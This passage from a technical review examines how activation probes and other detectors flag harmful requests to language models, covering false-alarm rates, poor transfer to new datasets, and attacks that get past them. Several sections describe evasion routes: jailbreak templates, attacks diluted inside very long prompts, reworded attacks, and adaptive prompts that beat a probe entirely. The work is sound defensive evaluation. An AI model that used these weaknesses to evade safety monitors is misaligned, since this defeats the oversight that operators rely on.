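If harmful requests become ten times rarer, the false-positive rate must also fall about tenfold to keep precision the same.

A detector with 8% precision would be a poor basis for blocking anyone, but it can be a good first filter. Each alarm multiplies the odds of harm by T/F, which is 90 in the first example, so the odds rise from 1 in 999 to about 1 in 11. The filter also sends only about 1.1% of requests on for further checking. If a second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, the chance of harm when both raised an alarm would be 89%. Real pairs of detectors gain less because they tend to share mistakes.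 For example, a harmless question about poisons is likely to mislead both.

### Checking the same text many times

In streaming detection, every token is another chance for a false alarm. If a probe checks 500 tokens, and each check has a 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in the whole text is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^500 ≈ 4.9%

The 4.9% figure assumes that errors are independent, but they aren't. Neighboring hidden states depend on almost the same text, and smoothing makes their scores even more alike, so a probe that is wrong at one token is often wrong at the next. The average is 0.05 wrongly flagged tokens per text whether or not the errors cluster. If they always came in runs of 20, only about one text in 400 would contain any. The 4.9% is therefore close to the worst case, and an operator has to count alarms on whole texts to learn the actual rate. Errors also cluster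 by subject, so a toxicologist might get a false alarm in every other conversation while most users never get one.

A detector that works well when it checks a request once can fail when it checks repeatedly. *Before the Last Token* trained probes on only the last token of each request, so there was little reason to expect sensible scores at other tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 23% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a dataset of safe questions that sound dangerous. Using the highest score over all tokens instead flagged every XSTest request, on all three models in the study. For Llama, the scores for these requests averaged 0.229 at the last token, but the highest scores averaged 0.998.

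### Do probes learn harm or wording?

New data can mean a new generator for an image detector, and it usually means requests from a new source for a probe on a language model. FlowGuard, an image detector, missed about a third of the unsafe images from two of the four generators outside its training set.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that probes mostly learn how harmful requests are worded. They trained support vector machines on the last token's hidden state in the last layer of seven language models. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. On new examples from the same datasets, accuracy was at least 98.8%. The table shows results for three of the models on three other datasets.

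| Model | Harmful training set | HarmBench requests caught | AdvBench requests caught | Harmless Dolly instructions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 21.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | BeaverTailsEval | 21.0% | 36.2% | 12.4% |
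| Qwen2.5-72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.5% | 6.9% | 5.2% |

Across all seven models, accuracy fell by 56 to 99 percentage points on the harmful datasets and by 4 to 21 on Dolly. A badly placed threshold can't fully explain this, because in nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged HarmBench requests less often than harmless Dolly instructions. Sentence form may be one reason. Alpaca and AdvBench both consist of instructions, while ForbiddenQuestions, judging by its name, consists of questions. A probe could do well in training by distinguishing questions from instructions, and would then classify AdvBench requests as harmless.

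Wang and colleagues ran several experiments to find out what the probes had learned. In one, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request but kept the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that were at least 98.6% accurate on the original data flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless versions. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless versions, and on the two datasets tested, the share the probes classified correctly rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. Both versions were harmless, so the difference must come from the wording. The complementary test would reword the harmful requests and count how many the probe then misses.

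The probes also reacted to single words. They flagged 40% to 80% of harmless XSTest requests such as "How to kill a Python process".

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, was also more than 95% accurate on most of the familiar datasets. This shows that the usual test is easy to pass, but not that the probes pass it by counting words. The replacement experiment also produced some strange sentences, because GPT-4o was told to use words that look or sound similar. In one example, "launder money" became "lauder clothes". The training data also contained no harmless requests worded like the harmful ones, so the probes were not trained to tell the two apart.

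The models had information that the probes lacked. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models whether requests were safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the requests in each of four datasets. Choosing another layer did not help the probes, since those on the first, middle and last layers all did well on familiar data but caught fewer than half of the requests in AdvBench.

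### Probes that transfer better

The probes in *Before the Last Token* did far better on the same two harmful datasets. They were trained on data made for SafeSwitch, an earlier safety system. On Llama-3.1-8B and two other models, they caught 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench and 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench. On the same Llama model, the best probe of Wang and colleagues caught 42% of AdvBench and 29% of HarmBench. The near-total failure in *False Sense of Security* is therefore not typical of all probes, and the difference most likely comes from the training data. However, the SafeSwitch-style probes flagged 23% to 36% of XSTest, so dangerous-sounding words still caused false alarms.

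*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured the drop in performance on new data more systematically, using 18 datasets of harmful requests, jailbreaks, other attacks and ordinary prompts. Fomin left out one dataset at a time, trained a linear probe on the rest and tested it on the one left out. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test examples come from the same datasets, and 0.912 on left-out datasets. This means the chance of ranking a harmful prompt below a harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. For three other models, AUROC on left-out datasets was between 0.829 and 0.920.

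The detection rates behind these averages vary widely by dataset and model. At the default threshold, the Llama probe caught 91% of AdvBench but only 43% of HarmBench. It also caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a set of attacks on AI agents, while a probe on the small model Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of them.

About two thirds of Fomin's datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, and a separate classifier could identify a prompt's dataset from the hidden state 89% of the time. A probe could therefore learn to recognize datasets instead of attacks, although it isn't clear how much of the drop in performance on new data this explains. Removing 14 suspicious features from a related classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, and none of seven standard remedies eliminated the drop.

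*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a later study, reported better results with more elaborate probes that combine scores from all tokens. It used 13 datasets, again leaving one out at a time. The average AUROC on the left-out harmful datasets was between 0.91 and 0.97, depending on the model, layer and probe.

They also tested appending an instruction to the request and reading the hidden state at the end of the instruction. Telling the model to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the AUROC of a simple single-token probe by up to about four percentage points. Telling it to classify the input as "A" or "B", without saying what the letters meant, helped about as much. But on Llama, at a false-positive rate of 1%, the probe caught an average of 51% of harmful prompts when the instruction named the real classes, 23% when it used the letters, and 31% without any instruction.

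A probe can have a high AUROC and still detect almost nothing at a strict threshold. With the malicious-or-benign instruction, the single-token probe on Qwen3.5-9B had an AUROC of 0.90 on Mosscap, a set of prompt injections, but caught only 0.5% of the attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes recognize harmfulness itself.

Better training data can reduce the dependence on surface patterns. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, studied probes that look for hidden instructions in the material an AI agent reads. Text length and position in the conversation were enough to reach an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test, without any hidden states. They then added matched harmless examples to the training data, such as the same conversation without the injection. In applications covered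 in training, this cut false alarms on injection-free conversations from 41–80% to 4–27%. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the new probe still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but the share of attacks it caught depended on the model and on how the threshold was set.

### An earlier test on unfamiliar conversations

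In their 2025 study of high-stakes interactions, McKenzie and colleagues tested probes on data very different from the training examples. They trained the probes entirely on conversations that GPT-4o generated, after removing those that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily. The test data came from six existing datasets, including medical notes, mental health discussions and requests to use software tools. The probes' mean AUROC was above 0.91, but their detection rate at a strict threshold was 43%.

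The test was easier than real use in one respect, because McKenzie and colleagues left out conversations that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. GPT-4o also labeled both the training and the test data, so a probe could score well by learning GPT-4o's particular criteria for high stakes. Human checks of the labels give some reassurance. An online summary of the study by McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues reports 86.7% agreement between people and GPT-4o, compared with 77.6% between pairs of people.

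Adding 32 labeled conversations from the new source raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. An operator who can label a few hundred real conversations may therefore improve detection more that way than by designing a better probe.

Single words could still change the probe's rating. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not the same question without the word "emergency". It also gave lower scores to dangerous requests that contained jokes or ethical-sounding language, or that followed a harmless request in the same message.

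### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues tested which changes in the input break a probe. Their cyberattack probes read a layer halfway through the model. They trained the probes on 3,175 examples, all short prompts except for 41 multi-turn conversations. The tests included attacks hidden in very long prompts full of code, attacks that developed over several turns, published jailbreaks, and attacks that another language model had reworded to disguise them. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

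The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed, and the last column shows the share of long harmless prompts it flagged. Gemini 2.5 Flash was given written instructions to act as a classifier.

| Detector | Short | Long | Several turns | Published jailbreaks | Reworded | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
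| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Attention pooling | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
| Rolling attention windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Prompt length reduced detection the most. An attack of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a 900,000-token prompt, so it hardly affects the mean. Attention pooling can in principle give those 100 tokens most of the weight, but it was trained on short prompts and missed 88% of the attacks in long ones. Kramár and colleagues say its main problem on long texts is false alarms, but in these results the problem was missed attacks.

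Taking the highest score avoids this dilution, but repeated checks give a long text more chances to trigger a false alarm. One such probe, with 20 scoring directions, flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts and 82% of long ones. The moving average, which also keeps its highest value, flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. A probe that averaged scores over ten-token windows before taking the maximum worked much better. It missed 3% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, even though it was trained only on short texts and brief conversations.

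Training an attention probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to improve programs by trial and error, tested about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at ones that also rely on maximum scores.

None of the designs solved everything. The rolling-window probe still missed 42% of the reworded attacks. It also missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns, perhaps because the training set had so few of them. These rates depend on the thresholds, which the researchers set by counting false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks.

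A language model can make up for some of these weaknesses. In the combined system, two thresholds determine what happens to each request:

- score at or below τ_1: let the request through
- score between τ_1 and τ_2: ask the language model
- score at or above τ_2: flag the request

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as its language model, this system can match Flash alone at roughly one fiftieth of the cost. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar saving with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, which did as well reading only the 40% of cases where their probe was least certain as it did reading all of them.

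Setting τ_1 lower sends the language model more of the low-scoring attacks that it would otherwise never see, at a higher cost.

### Two kinds of adversarial test

Many adversarial tests use prompts written to get past a different filter or model. They show whether a detector can handle attacks already in circulation, which matters because many users copy published jailbreaks. But they don't cover attackers who can try prompts on the detector itself and change them until one works.

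The image detectors were tested on adversarial prompts made for other targets. On these prompts, IGD's accuracy averaged 93.8%, NDM flagged at least 93.5%, and Wukong's AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.92. The jailbreaks and reworded attacks in the Gemini study were not tailored to its probe either, since their wording did not depend on the probe's scores.

*Before the Last Token* measures how much published jailbreak templates reduce detection. Its probes caught about 95% of harmful requests from the SorryBench dataset. When the same requests appeared inside the templates, the probes caught 72% on Llama, 87% on Mistral and 64% on OLMo. Making the probes wider did not reliably help. In the missed jailbreaks where the original request could be located, the probe always gave a high score somewhere within that request, but the score had dropped by the last token.

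A method that follows the hidden states through the whole request recovered most of these cases. It reduces each token's hidden state to 64 numbers, z_t, and fits one statistical model to the sequences from harmful requests and another to those from harmless ones. The score is the average difference per token:

score = (1/T)·[log p_harmful(z_1, …, z_T) − log p_harmless(z_1, …, z_T)]

This method caught 97% to 98% of the jailbreaks and flagged 6% to 15% of XSTest, less than the original probes flagged. But the XSTest requests were not wrapped in jailbreak templates, so the method might partly be reacting to the templates or to the jailbreaks' greater length. Testing it on harmless requests inside the same templates would show whether it is.

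Attacks on the detector itself are a much harder test. In one such test, paid red-teamers made 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's probe-based system and found one high-risk vulnerability. The system combines the probe with a larger classifier, so this result doesn't show how well the probe would do alone.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a probe that read a middle layer and blocked 89 of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts, but none of 300 prompts from an adaptive attack. All 300 scored well below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would have been a poor solution, because the probe already blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in the same benchmark.

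The two results measure failure differently. Anthropic counted only attacks that got detailed answers to most of its questions, while the other study counted every prompt that the probe failed to block.

Attackers can generally weaken a detector by optimizing their prompts against it. McKenzie and colleagues therefore advise against relying on a single probe for critical decisions. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their improvements do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. *Safety Beyond the Interface* leaves adversarial robustness to future work.

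### What a trustworthy evaluation must report

An evaluation should give enough detail for an operator to estimate how the detector would perform on real traffic:

- **Labels.** State whether each label describes the request or the output, and who or what assigned it.
- **New sources.** Leave whole datasets out of training and give the result for each one, since an average can hide a dataset on which the detector catches almost nothing.
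- **Matched harmless examples.** Include harmless cases with the same subject, format and length as the harmful ones, and compare the detector with a filter that uses only keywords or text length.
- **Thresholds.** Fix the threshold before the test, then give the true-positive and false-positive rates on new data. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, the threshold that blocked 26% of the benchmark's harmless prompts was meant to block 1% of ordinary instructions.
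- **Whole runs.** Count false alarms per text or image, with as many checks as the detector makes in use.
- **Sample size.** If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless cases without a single alarm.
- **Precision.** Give the expected share of correct alarms for a realistic share of harmful requests.
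- **Timing.** Record the step or token of each alarm and whether the harmful content had already appeared. For claims about a particular image or answer, compare outputs from the same prompt.
- **Attacks.** Say whether the attackers targeted this detector or another one, what they could see of its responses, how many attempts they made and what counted as a success.
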